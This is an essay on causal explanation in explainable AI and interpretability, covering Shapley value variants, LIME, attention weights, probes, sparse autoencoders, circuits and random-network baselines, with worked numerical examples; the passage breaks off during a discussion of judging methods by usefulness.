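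James Woodward ties causal explanation to what would change under an intervention, and Karimi (2026), in *Position*, applies this idea to AI. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. One variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. A barometer's needle predicts storms well, but moving it by hand does not change the weather, so the needle does not cause the storms.

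The two accounts usually agree, though they require different amounts of detail. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses Alex John London's example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They could still meet Woodward's standard for explaining why a headache went away, because trials can show that it would have lasted longer without the pill. Their explanation also met Lewis's standard, though they knew very little of the causal history.

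The causal-history and difference-making accounts disagree when there is a backup. Suppose the bank's software checks an applicant's savings first and looks for a guarantor only if there are none. For an applicant who has both, the savings are part of the causal history of the approval and the guarantor is not, because the software never looked for one. But without the savings, the software would have found the guarantor and made the same decision, so a simple test of difference-making gives the savings no role. Followers of Woodward can repair the test by holding fixed the fact that the second check did not run. Removing the savings then changes the decision. Nobody could run the repaired test from inputs and outputs alone, because it requires knowing the order of the checks.

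### Explanations without causes

Older theories of explanation did not require explanations to be causal. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) describes how Hempel treated causal explanation as a special case of deduction from laws. For example, one can explain the volume of a gas by deducing it from the gas law and some measurements, even though the law does not specify which quantity is the cause. Salmon later urged his colleagues to bring causes back into explanation.

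The philosopher Marc Lange defends non-causal explanation with examples from mathematics. In one, a mother fails to divide 23 whole strawberries equally among her three children because 23 is not divisible by 3. Her failure had causes, such as the movements of her hands, but they are irrelevant because every other way of handing out the strawberries would also have failed. Lange thinks the arithmetic explains the failure by showing that it was inevitable in a stronger sense than any causal law could make it.

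Similar cases occur in machine learning. Suppose a model scores loan applicants by adding up two weighted yes-or-no features, and approves anyone whose score is above some threshold. No amount of training can teach it to approve only the applicants who have exactly one of the features. The scores of the two applicants it should approve, (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to the same total as the scores of the two it should refuse, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first two scores therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the other two are both at or below it. We can explain why training failed in this way without describing any of the training steps.

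Other philosophers, including Alexander Reutlinger, reply that such cases still show what would have happened if things had been different. With 24 strawberries, each child would have received eight. If the developers had wanted to approve everyone with at least one of the features, training could have succeeded. On this view, causal and non-causal explanations both show what the explanandum depends on.

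The reply gives both sides a common test, but it doesn't make arithmetic a cause. Adding a strawberry is an ordinary intervention, but no intervention could make 23 divisible by 3. Lange can also object that the question is why *this* task was impossible, so the numbers of strawberries and children are already part of it. The test is still useful for explanation methods, because it requires that a true statement about a model identify something the prediction depends on before it counts as an explanation.

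### Descriptions, justifications and rules

Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI*, list several kinds of non-causal explanation, without claiming that the list is complete. Descriptive explanations give something's properties and the categories it belongs to. Justificatory explanations give reasons why a decision is good. Deontic explanations are justifications based on permissions, obligations and prohibitions. Contrastive explanations concern alternative events instead of causes. They interpret the GDPR as requiring descriptions mostly before a decision, causal explanations mostly after it, and justifications at both stages.

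Whether a description counts as an explanation depends on the explanandum. The statement "the bank uses a neural network trained on ten years of loans" may be what the law requires, but it does not explain any particular refusal. It could, however, help to explain why the model still penalises an occupation that was risky nine years ago.

A justification can be sound without explaining the decision. "It is imprudent to lend to people with debts this high" may be a good reason to refuse an applicant even if the network refused because of the applicant's postcode. Other justifications do explain the decision. In an example from Sovrano and colleagues, a father in Italy wants to remove his 14-year-old son's WhatsApp account. EU law lets children consent to such services themselves from the age of 16, unless a country sets a lower limit, and Italy's limit is 14. An automated system applies the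 Italian rule and rejects the father's request. Citing the rule both justifies the rejection and causally explains it, because the system used this rule and would have reached a different result with a limit of 16.

If a neural network had learned from past cases to reject such requests, the same rule would justify its answer equally well. But the network might have learned to respond to something else, such as the wording of the father's message. The rule could still belong to the causal history of the answer in Lewis's sense, since it shaped the decisions in the training data, even if the network did not apply it.

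It is odd to list contrastive explanations as non-causal. "The bank would have approved you with a debt of 2" describes the result of changing an input, which is what Woodward means by a causal claim. Sovrano and colleagues themselves mention a proposal to use counterfactuals to provide *causal* explanations under the GDPR.

### Is a causal meaning optional?

Palacio and colleagues include Lewis's definition in their collection but do not adopt it. They regard causality as fundamental to explanation but not indispensable, partly because they want a framework that covers every method. Causal status belongs to the interpretation of an output, as their "why" question implies. They think a causal interpretation is more likely to withstand scrutiny if the method uses causal theory.

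The paper gives the example of an unfair model, which people can stop using without knowing the cause of the unfairness. An auditor could establish from a bank's records alone that its model approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. To repair the model, however, the bank would need to know whether the model uses the applicant's sex or something that differs between men and women, such as part-time work. But if "unfair" means that the model would have decided differently about a woman had she been a man, then the finding of unfairness is already causal.

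A gap in approval rates is a useful finding in either case, but it doesn't explain any decision. Palacio and colleagues can call it an explanation because they define explanation as description that helps people understand. It would be clearer to say that explanation methods can produce useful results that are not explanations.

Karimi takes the opposite position and argues that causal models are both sufficient and necessary for explaining AI. A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation showing how its value depends on its direct causes and on outside influences. Karimi sorts the questions people ask about AI into six types, from what generates the data to why a decision would have been different, and proves that anyone with the true causal model can answer them all. The sufficiency proof is weaker than it seems, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete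 answer as one that matches the true causal model's predictions. The necessity claim is also too broad if it covers every explanation, since the developers need only arithmetic to see why their weighted sum cannot learn their rule. For questions about why a model made a particular decision, though, Karimi's position is much more convincing than the view that a causal meaning is optional.

### Causes of the output and causes in the world

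Karimi also separates the causal model of an AI system from the causal model of the world. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world, while a question about feature weights concerns the AI system. In a doctoral dissertation, Freiesleben combines this distinction with the one between associative and causal explanations, which gives four types of claim. For loans, they might look like this:

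| | About the model | About borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | The model refuses women more often than men | People with high debts default more often |
| Causal | The model would have approved this applicant with a debt of 2 on the form | Cutting this applicant's debt would make default less likely |

A claim about what causes a model's prediction needs different evidence from a claim about what causes the outcome it predicts. An applicant who lied about the debt would get the loan, but would be no more likely to repay it. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that a model's input always causes its prediction, but that it rarely makes sense to treat the input as a cause of the thing predicted. For example, a photograph of an old man may cause a network to predict "old", but the photograph is not a cause of his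 age.

Confusing these claims can be dangerous. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) considers a model that predicts mortality in an intensive care unit. If doctors use its explanations to choose medications, they are assuming that a change in treatment will affect the patient and not just the prediction. Suppose the records of 200 patients are as follows, and doctors gave a certain drug mostly to the severe cases:

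| Patients | Died with the drug | Died without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Mild | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All | 33 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

If the severity of a case explains who received the drug, the drug reduces mortality from 60 to 40 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent in mild ones. But a model whose only input is whether a patient received the drug will predict a 33 per cent risk of death with it and 20 per cent without it. An attribution method would correctly report that the drug raises the *predicted* risk. A doctor who concluded from this that the drug was harming patients would withdraw a treatment that saves lives.

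An accurate model with all the relevant features can mislead in the same way. *cc-Shapley*, a 2026 paper on feature importance, reports spurious associations in problems with only two features. Suppose half of all patients have an infection, half have just been vaccinated, and the two are independent. Either one causes a fever, and nothing else does. A patient with a fever and no vaccination must have the infection, but only half of vaccinated patients with a fever have it. For a patient with a fever, a perfect model will therefore lower its estimated probability of infection from 100 to 50 per cent when someone enters the vaccination, although the vaccination has no effect on the infection in this example.

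Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, concludes that purpose-built models can support causal inference but standard predictive models cannot. Carloni and colleagues reviewed 51 publications, some of which use explanation methods more modestly, to suggest causal hypotheses for scientists to test. Used this way, the attribution in the intensive care unit would be a reason to examine who receives the drug, and perhaps to run a trial.

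The word "counterfactual" adds to the confusion. As Carloni and colleagues point out, a counterfactual in causal theory is a claim about what would have happened if someone had changed the past, rather than an altered input. If the refused applicant had taken a better-paid job a year ago, their income would have been higher, but they might also have needed a larger mortgage. The XAI counterfactual changes the income on the form but leaves the debt as it was.

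### Two features that are always equal

Shapley values can depend heavily on this distinction. Suppose half of a town's population lives in one district. Everyone in the district belongs to a minority, and nobody outside it does. A lender's model receives two features for each applicant, district residence and minority membership, each coded as 0 or 1. It uses only district residence, and outputs 1 (refuse) for residents and 0 (approve) for everyone else. For an applicant from the district, both features are 1 and the output is 1. The average output is 1/2, so the Shapley values divide a difference of 1/2 between the two features.

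To do so, a method needs the average output when it includes only some of the features. The *conditional* version averages over the people who share the applicant's values for those features. The *interventional* version sets the included features to the applicant's values and draws the others from the whole population, even if this creates combinations that no real person has.

| Included features | Interventional average | Conditional average |
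|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| District | 1 | 1 |
| Minority status | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the entry for minority status. The conditional average is 1, because everyone in the minority lives in the district. Setting minority status to 1 and drawing the district at random gives 1/2, because the model ignores minority status.

In the interventional version, adding the district raises the average by 1/2 whether it comes first or second, and adding minority status never changes it, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 0). In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives (1/4, 1/4).

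*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a more general example, in which the second feature, which the model does not use, matches the first with probability *p*. For an applicant whose features are both 1, the second feature's conditional Shapley value is (*p* − 1/2)/2, which is 0.2 if the features match 90 per cent of the time and −0.2 if they match 10 per cent of the time. Its interventional value is always 0.

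The values (1/2, 0) support the causal claim that, on average, setting the district on the form to this applicant's value pushes the model's output towards refusal, while setting minority status has no effect. The values (1/4, 1/4) support a claim about prediction, namely that someone who knew only that the applicant belonged to the minority could predict the refusal just as well as someone who knew only the district. The 1/4 for minority status does not imply that the model uses minority status, or that changing this entry on the form would help.

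*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate about whether a feature should get credit when changing it doesn't affect the output. Some researchers welcome this credit because it can reveal indirect influence, while others find it paradoxical. An auditor who suspects discrimination might well want a method that gives minority status a value above 0. But the conditional values would also be (1/4, 1/4) if the model used minority status and ignored the district. They can alert the auditor to a possible problem, but they can't show whether the lender uses minority status or a substitute for it.

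*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real datasets to argue that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. That is correct, but neither version can answer the other's question. Palacio and colleagues are right that an output has no causal meaning until somebody assigns one, but a method's procedure limits the causal claims that its output can support. A developer could not, for example, make the conditional 1/4 a measure of which inputs the model uses just by declaring it one.

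### Can LIME and SHAP support causal claims?

Palacio and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP "cannot provide interpretations grounded in causality". They argue that both methods query the model on unrealistic inputs and rely on an approximation whose inaccuracy nobody can rule out.

Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had already taken nearly the opposite view of the unrealistic inputs. They treat a model as a function whose inputs a researcher can set, so changing an input is an intervention on the model. An intervention breaks the usual link between a variable and its surroundings and can therefore produce combinations that never occur by themselves. They argue that confusion about SHAP arose because researchers did not carefully distinguish the probabilities after observing a feature from those after setting it. They conclude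 that a method should drop a feature by averaging over all its values, regardless of the other features' values, as interventional SHAP does.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the simpler unconditional one to approximate it. If Janzing and colleagues are right, this approximation makes the causal reading possible, and replacing it with a better estimate of the conditional average would rule out that reading.

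The town example supports them. The realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a model that uses the district gives the same outputs for both as a model that uses minority status, so a method that queried only these inputs could not tell the two models apart. Querying (1, 0) does distinguish them, but that input describes a resident of the district who does not belong to the minority, and no such person exists. Unrealistic inputs are therefore sometimes the only way to find out from queries which feature a model uses.

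They also have a cost. Consider another model for the same town:

output = 101 × district − 100 × minority status

This model gives the same output as the original one for everyone in the town, because their two features are equal. Its interventional Shapley values for the refused applicant are (50.5, −50). These values are correct, since entering (1, 0) would produce an output of 101. But each is at least 100 times the size of the difference they are meant to divide, which is 1/2, and they depend on combinations of features that no one in the town has. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland object to using the interventional version in risk management because it can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features.

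The objection is a good reason not to use (50.5, −50) to describe how the lender treats its customers. But it does not show that the values are non-causal, because they describe what would happen if someone changed the inputs, for instance by mistyping an entry.

Approximation does not rule out a causal meaning either. A clinical trial with 100 patients still estimates a drug's effect, though imprecisely. Palacio and colleagues mean a different kind of inaccuracy, the mismatch between a simple surrogate and the model. But even a surrogate that fits badly can have weights with an exact causal meaning. The equal-weight linear fit to the lending rule is wrong about some applicants, yet its weight of 1/4 for savings is exactly the average change in the decision from adding savings. The fit recovers this average because each feature is switched on and off independently of the others across the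 eight cases, as in a well-designed experiment.

However, if LIME's linear model is fitted without the constant, savings get a weight of 1/8, which is not the average effect of adding them. A causal reading of LIME's weights therefore needs checking for the version in use. This is a narrower problem than Palacio and colleagues suggest, and elsewhere in the same paper they describe LIME and SHAP as working mainly through "counterfactual analysis".

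*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues more broadly that causal claims depend on suitable experiments and on assumptions about hidden common causes, measurement and the type of model, and that these conditions are often hard to meet in deep learning. It concludes that attributions based on association can at best suggest hypotheses, and that they may mislead people who mistake them for causal insight. This is right about conditional Shapley values and about any attribution applied to patients or borrowers. It is less convincing for a model on a computer, because a researcher can run the same network twice, changing only one number, so no hidden common cause can explain a difference in the output.

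LIME and interventional SHAP can therefore support causal claims about how switching features in a specified way affects a model's output. For an image, that might be the effect of greying out a patch, which may differ from the effect of removing the object in it. Neither method shows how the network produces the effect, or what would happen if the features changed in the world.

### The dispute over attention weights

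Attention weights raise the reverse problem, because they come from inside the network but involve no intervention. Palacio and colleagues mention a 2019 dispute about them and write that it undermines "any causal relation" people draw from attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that they could often replace a trained network's attention weights with very different ones and leave its prediction almost unchanged. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a prediction can have more than one explanation. They also objected to changing the weights separately from the network that learned to produce them.

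Both sides can be partly right, as a small calculation shows. Attention takes a weighted average of information from different locations. If two locations both contain the number 10, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of 10, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The two heatmaps would look like opposites, but the network would continue with the same number.

This shows that this particular change in the weights made no difference, but not that the original weights played no part. They belong to the causal history of the output, just as the savings did when the software had a guarantor in reserve. People who share Lewis's view of explanation will be more sympathetic to attention maps than people who look for difference-makers, even if they agree on the result of every experiment.

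A location with a larger weight also doesn't always contribute more to the average. Suppose a location with the number 1 has a weight of 0.8, and another with the number 10 has a weight of 0.2. The first adds 0.8 to the average and the second adds 2, so the darker spot on the heatmap contributes more than twice as much as the brighter one. In an image network, the number at each location may also depend on a larger region of the picture, so a bright spot doesn't necessarily mean that the network relied on the tissue directly beneath it.

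Palacio and colleagues therefore go too far. The dispute does undermine reading causal importance directly off a map. But a researcher can change the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network the same, which would show what effect the weights have. To find out whether the tissue matters, the researcher would need to alter the image instead. The two experiments can have different results, because a network might use information from that tissue through another route.

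### Observational, internally causal and externally causal methods

Bjøru and colleagues divide methods that explain a trained model into observational, internally causal and externally causal ones. Observational methods report associations. The doctoral thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* defines the two causal types. Internally causal methods measure the direct effect of a model's input features on its output, while externally causal methods measure the indirect effect of real-world concepts, which influence the output through the input.

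Conditional Shapley values are observational in this sense, and interventional ones are internally causal. Besides the model being explained, an externally causal method needs a causal model of the concepts and a way to turn concepts into inputs, such as a program that generates a photograph of a face from the entries "young" and "grey hair". Bjøru and colleagues built a test version for networks that classify photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits.

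Their example shows why a causal explanation has to specify its vocabulary. If "young" is the only concept, its whole effect on the prediction is direct. If the vocabulary also includes grey hair and glasses, part of the effect of age passes through them. If it includes every visible feature of a face, age has no direct effect, because it can change a photograph only by changing something visible. The total effect is the same in all three cases, and Bjøru and colleagues recommend it as the more consistent measure.

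However, the total effect depends on the causal model of the concepts, which may be wrong. Bjøru and colleagues treated the correlation between age and gender in CelebA as spurious and removed it. In their model of grey hair, about three quarters of people would not go grey at any age, because few people in the dataset have grey hair. They also warn that two fully specified causal models can both fit the data yet give opposite explanations of the same network, each with complete certainty.

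The lender in the divided town faces the same difficulty. Suppose that prejudice among landlords forces members of the minority to live in the district. Minority status then causes residence, and residence causes refusal. Setting minority status to 1 in the world would also set the district to 1, so the entry for minority status in the table of averages becomes 1 and the Shapley values become (1/4, 1/4). These match the conditional values, but now they measure causal effects in the world. If instead the parents' circumstances determined both where people live and whether they belong to the minority, changing minority status alone would not move anyone, and the values would be (1/2, 0). The lender's records look the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to find out how people came to live in the district.

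## What evidence supports a causal claim about a model's internals

A yes-or-no entry for causal status can separate interventional Shapley values from conditional ones, but it is too coarse for claims about a model's internals. Suppose researchers delete part of a language model's activations, and the model gets worse at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The entry would be "yes", because they changed something and measured the effect. The experiment supports the claim that the deletion lowers accuracy on the tested reviews, but it leaves open whether the model represents sentiment in the deleted part and whether any other part serves the same function.

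Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to be more specific about three things.

- The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the average drop in accuracy after the deletion.
- The intervention class is the set of changes that the claim covers, such as deleting some activations or replacing them with those from another text.
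- The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

Evidence can determine one quantity without determining another. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, their sum is identifiable but neither number is. The pairs (3, 7) and (6, 4) are in the same equivalence class because both add up to 10, so measuring the sum more precisely will not distinguish them.

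### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns whether A and B occur together, intervention whether changing A changes B, and counterfactuals whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues give the example of asking whether a layer of a language model represents sentiment. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each layer, so the question is about the list at one layer.

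At the level of association, researchers only observe the model. They collect the activations *a* at layer 12 for texts whose sentiment they know, and train a linear probe:

probability of positive = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from *w*, sums the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. In the example, the probe classifies 92 per cent of new texts correctly, which shows that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12. It does not show that the model represents sentiment there, because the model may never use the information the probe detects. The probe may also be detecting something other than sentiment. If most of the negative reviews are about horror films, a probe that detects horror will also score well, and only reviews in which genre and sentiment vary separately can show which one the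 probe detects.

An intervention changes the activations and lets the rest of the network run as usual. One common intervention deletes a direction. If *v* is a direction that separates positive from negative texts, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*

If a layer has only two activations, *a* = (2, 1), and the direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), then *a* · *v* = 2, and deleting the component along *v* leaves *a* − 2*v* = (0.8, −0.6). After this deletion, every text has the value 0 along *v*, so later layers can no longer use that direction to distinguish texts.

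*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that deleting a model's sentiment direction removed 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on a standard sentiment test. A model that scores 90 per cent where guessing would score 50 would fall to about 60 per cent. Deleting the direction only at commas, where the model seems to summarise the sentiment of the surrounding text, caused nearly half of the loss.

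Any large disturbance might harm a model, so a deletion experiment needs a comparison. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), deleting a sentiment direction lowered the language model Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 37.2 percentage points, while deleting random directions of the same size lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points in any of three models. This is good evidence that the direction affects the models' answers under the tested conditions. It does not show that the direction is *the* sentiment mechanism, or that it matters equally for customer complaints.

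In steering, researchers add a direction instead of deleting it. If the model's text becomes more cheerful as they add more of *v*, they have found a way to control how cheerful the text is. But *v* may also make the text more polite, and the model may not normally use *v* to produce cheerful text.

A counterfactual claim is about a single text. Deleting the direction could reduce accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent without changing the model's answer to a particular review. Pearl's method for such claims has three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer the outside factors behind this run from everything observed about it. The second, action, is to set the activations to another value, such as the one they have for a negative review. The third, prediction, is to work out the new answer with the outside factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching, which copies activations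 from one text's run into another's, performs only the action step. The other two steps require a structural model of how hidden variables interact.

This seems too strict for claims about the activations themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network and its inputs as a structural causal model whose equations are the network's own computations. The only outside factors are then the text and any random numbers, and researchers can keep both fixed while they rerun the network with changed activations. Joshi and colleagues' objection is stronger against a claim like "the model would have answered differently if it had taken the review to be negative". Researchers would first have to decide which activations make up the model's view of the review and which others should change with them.

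| Level | Evidence about sentiment | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts the sentiment of new texts from layer 12 | Sentiment is decodable from layer 12 | The model represents or computes sentiment there |
| Intervention | Changing layer 12 changes the model's average accuracy | Layer 12 affects the answers under the tested conditions | Layer 12 is the only mechanism, or matters equally for other texts |
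| Counterfactual | Changing layer 12 reverses the answer to one review, with everything else about the run held fixed | The change would have made the difference in this run | The same is true of other reviews, or layer 12 "encodes" sentiment |

The word "encodes" is a problem at every level of evidence. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method reached. The figure falls to 47 per cent without the cases that rest only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The coding treated "encodes" as counterfactual language and ignored hedges such as "may encode". Yet in one of their own examples, a counterfactual result does not justify saying that a layer "encodes" something. As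 Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, the study therefore measures how easily readers could misunderstand such claims, not how many are wrong.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe looks for a concept that researchers have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts that nobody has specified. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which must be 0 for any given piece of text. One common version minimises

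(error in rebuilding *a*)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the latents)

where λ sets how strongly training favours small and zero values. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept, such as praise. Because there can be tens of thousands of latents, they often ask a language model to describe each one from the texts that activate it, and then test whether the description predicts where else the latent is active.

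Researchers use circuit discovery to look for circuits like the one in the GPT-2 study of names. Joshi and colleagues set out what researchers want to show with SAEs, automatic descriptions and circuits, and what the evidence supports. They discuss probes separately, in similar terms.

| Method | What researchers want to show | What the evidence supports | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model represents the concept | A classifier can read the concept from the activations | Association |
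| Sparse autoencoder | The latents correspond to a unique set of concepts | A sparse set of latents rebuilds the training activations well | Association |
| Automatic description | The latent stands for the concept in its description | The description predicts when the latent is active in new text | Association |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Switching off the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |

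Without a penalty on its latents, an SAE has no unique solution. If two latents measure speech and music, another two could measure their sum and difference and reconstruct the activations equally well. The penalty favours solutions with few active latents, but several such solutions may still score about the same.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite experiments in which about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, possibly because the smaller one had no room for them. The experiments also found that latents from the larger SAE break down into combinations of latents from the smaller one, which makes it hard to regard either set as the model's basic units. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), circuits vary too, and researchers can get a substantially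 different one for the same behaviour by paraphrasing the prompts or choosing other, equivalent examples.

Lin and Liu think many papers treat a good test score as if it established a mechanism. Of the ten interpretability papers they examined, five did this fully and three did it partly. None had a section on the assumptions needed to draw a causal conclusion from the score. Lin and Liu also report finding no such section in a set of 30 papers, but their coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not be expected to include one. The ten papers are better evidence, though Lin and Liu chose them deliberately and do not claim that they represent the field.

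### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a method finds an explanation in a system that cannot contain the relevant mechanism.

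Its demonstration with the random-weight version of BERT applies two standard analyses to 300 sentences from film reviews. For each sentence, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over all the words. They then extracted the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most, and calculated each component's correlation with sentiment. They marked every correlation with a p-value below 0.05. Even if no component were related to sentiment, about one test in twenty would pass this threshold by chance.

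With 200 tests at a threshold of 0.05, about ten would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it to 0.00025. The researchers deliberately made no such correction, and they do not expect their weak correlations to remain significant after one.

The probes in the other analysis also had some success, probably because a random network's activations still carry information about the words. The useful test is therefore whether a probe does better on a trained network than on a random one.

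To find out, the researchers trained probes on the ordinary BERT and on 100 versions with fresh random weights, this time with 1,000 sentences. If *k* of *B* random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers were starting to score higher. When the researchers probed for parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks.

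In a third test, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160m. Here the random versions kept the trained model's initial numerical codes for words. These codes already contained a good deal of geographic information, but probes still did better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones.

If a probe is no more accurate on a trained model's layer than on random networks, its accuracy is weak evidence that the layer *computes* information about sentiment or grammar, since much of that information may come directly from the words. The layer may still contain the information.

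SAEs have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the automatic descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Scores were near chance when random noise replaced each token's embedding in the trained model, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

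The latents still differed in kind. In random networks, they tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every layer, while in trained networks they became less tied to single words in later layers. "This latent responds to the word *film*" can accurately describe a latent in a random network, so the accuracy of such a description is not a sign that training produced a concept.

The way researchers compare random and trained networks can also mislead them. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) reports that attributions looked similar for both, and suggests that a network's architecture shapes simple visual features even before training. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity to two choices. The comparison ignored signs, so attributions of +3 and −2 counted as identical to −3 and +2. It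 also included pixels that integrated gradients scores as 0 in every network because they match the method's reference image. With the signs restored and those pixels excluded, the integrated-gradients attributions for the two networks were uncorrelated. These attributions therefore do depend on training, but people who see a heatmap without signs could still find the two networks hard to tell apart.

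A fully random network is usually a poor comparison for deletions like the one in the sentiment example, because it cannot classify reviews and so has no accuracy to lose. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of models' explanations of themselves, describes two alternatives. One is a random direction that matches the typical spread of the activations. The other is a direction fitted by the same procedure to shuffled labels, which shows whether the procedure would produce an effect even without a real concept to find. Shuffling the labels was the stricter test. The random directions in *Nine Emotion Centroids* rule out the possibility that any deletion of that size does the damage, but they cannot rule out an effect of the fitting procedure.

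### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that people often group together as "fragility".

- In estimation error, a result depends on chance or on incidental choices, such as which 300 sentences the researchers used or how many correlations they tested.
- In misspecification, even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, no single direction will describe a model that handles sarcasm and plain criticism in separate ways.
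- In non-identifiability, several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- In a mismatch between estimand and claim, researchers measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another, as when they find that sentiment is decodable and report that the model computes it.

The random BERT demonstration involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Standard statistics can reduce estimation error, and comparisons with random networks can expose many mismatches, but neither solves non-identifiability, the deepest of the four problems according to the paper. More data of the same kind would only confirm that all the rival explanations fit.

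### When either of two switches is enough

Interventions can leave several explanations standing when a system has more than one way to produce the same behaviour. The paper gives a minimal example, which works like a lamp with two switches. An input *X* of 1 turns on both switches, A and B, and an input of 0 leaves both off. The lamp is on if at least one switch is on:

A = *X*, B = *X*, lamp = A or B

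To test a proposed circuit, researchers often switch off everything outside it and check whether the behaviour stays the same. The lamp still follows *X* if they keep only switch A, only switch B, or both, so three circuits pass the test perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. It also rules out the circuit with both switches, which is the only complete description of the lamp.

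Other researchers might switch off A alone and find that nothing changes. One team would correctly report that A is enough to work the lamp, and the other would correctly report that switching off A makes no difference. The same overdetermination arose in the bank network that used the larger of two identical results, and it occurs in real networks when other pathways compensate for a deleted component.

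The circuits can be separated by turning on one switch while the input is 0.

| Test | Actual lamp | Prediction from A alone | Prediction from B alone | Prediction from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 1 | On | On | On | On |
| *X* = 0 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| *X* = 0, A forced on | On | On | Off | On |
| *X* = 0, B forced on | On | Off | On | On |

Only the circuit with both switches predicts every result. This solution depends on knowing where the switches are. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active for only some texts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that finding the interventions that would reveal such a pathway is an open problem.

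The ambiguity also appears in networks that researchers can search completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found multiple circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and multiple interpretations of a single circuit. Several algorithms also passed the usual causal tests for the same network. Incomplete search is therefore not the only source of the ambiguity, though these results do not show how many explanations a large language model allows.

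Moving up Pearl's levels to counterfactuals would not remove the ambiguity either. When *X* is 1, the lamp would have stayed on without A, and it would also have stayed on without B. Both claims are correct, but together they might suggest that neither switch matters. For the original circuit test, a more informative entry under "causal status" would give the estimand as how well the lamp follows *X*, and the intervention as switching off everything outside the circuit. It would also list A, B and both together as explanations that the test cannot tell apart.

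### Is it enough for a method to be useful?

Some researchers think interpretability does not need unique explanations. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others proposed that researchers should choose practical tasks where success would mean progress towards a larger goal, and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. On this view, a company that uses a probe to find angry customer emails does not need to know whether the model "represents" anger, as long as the probe finds the emails.

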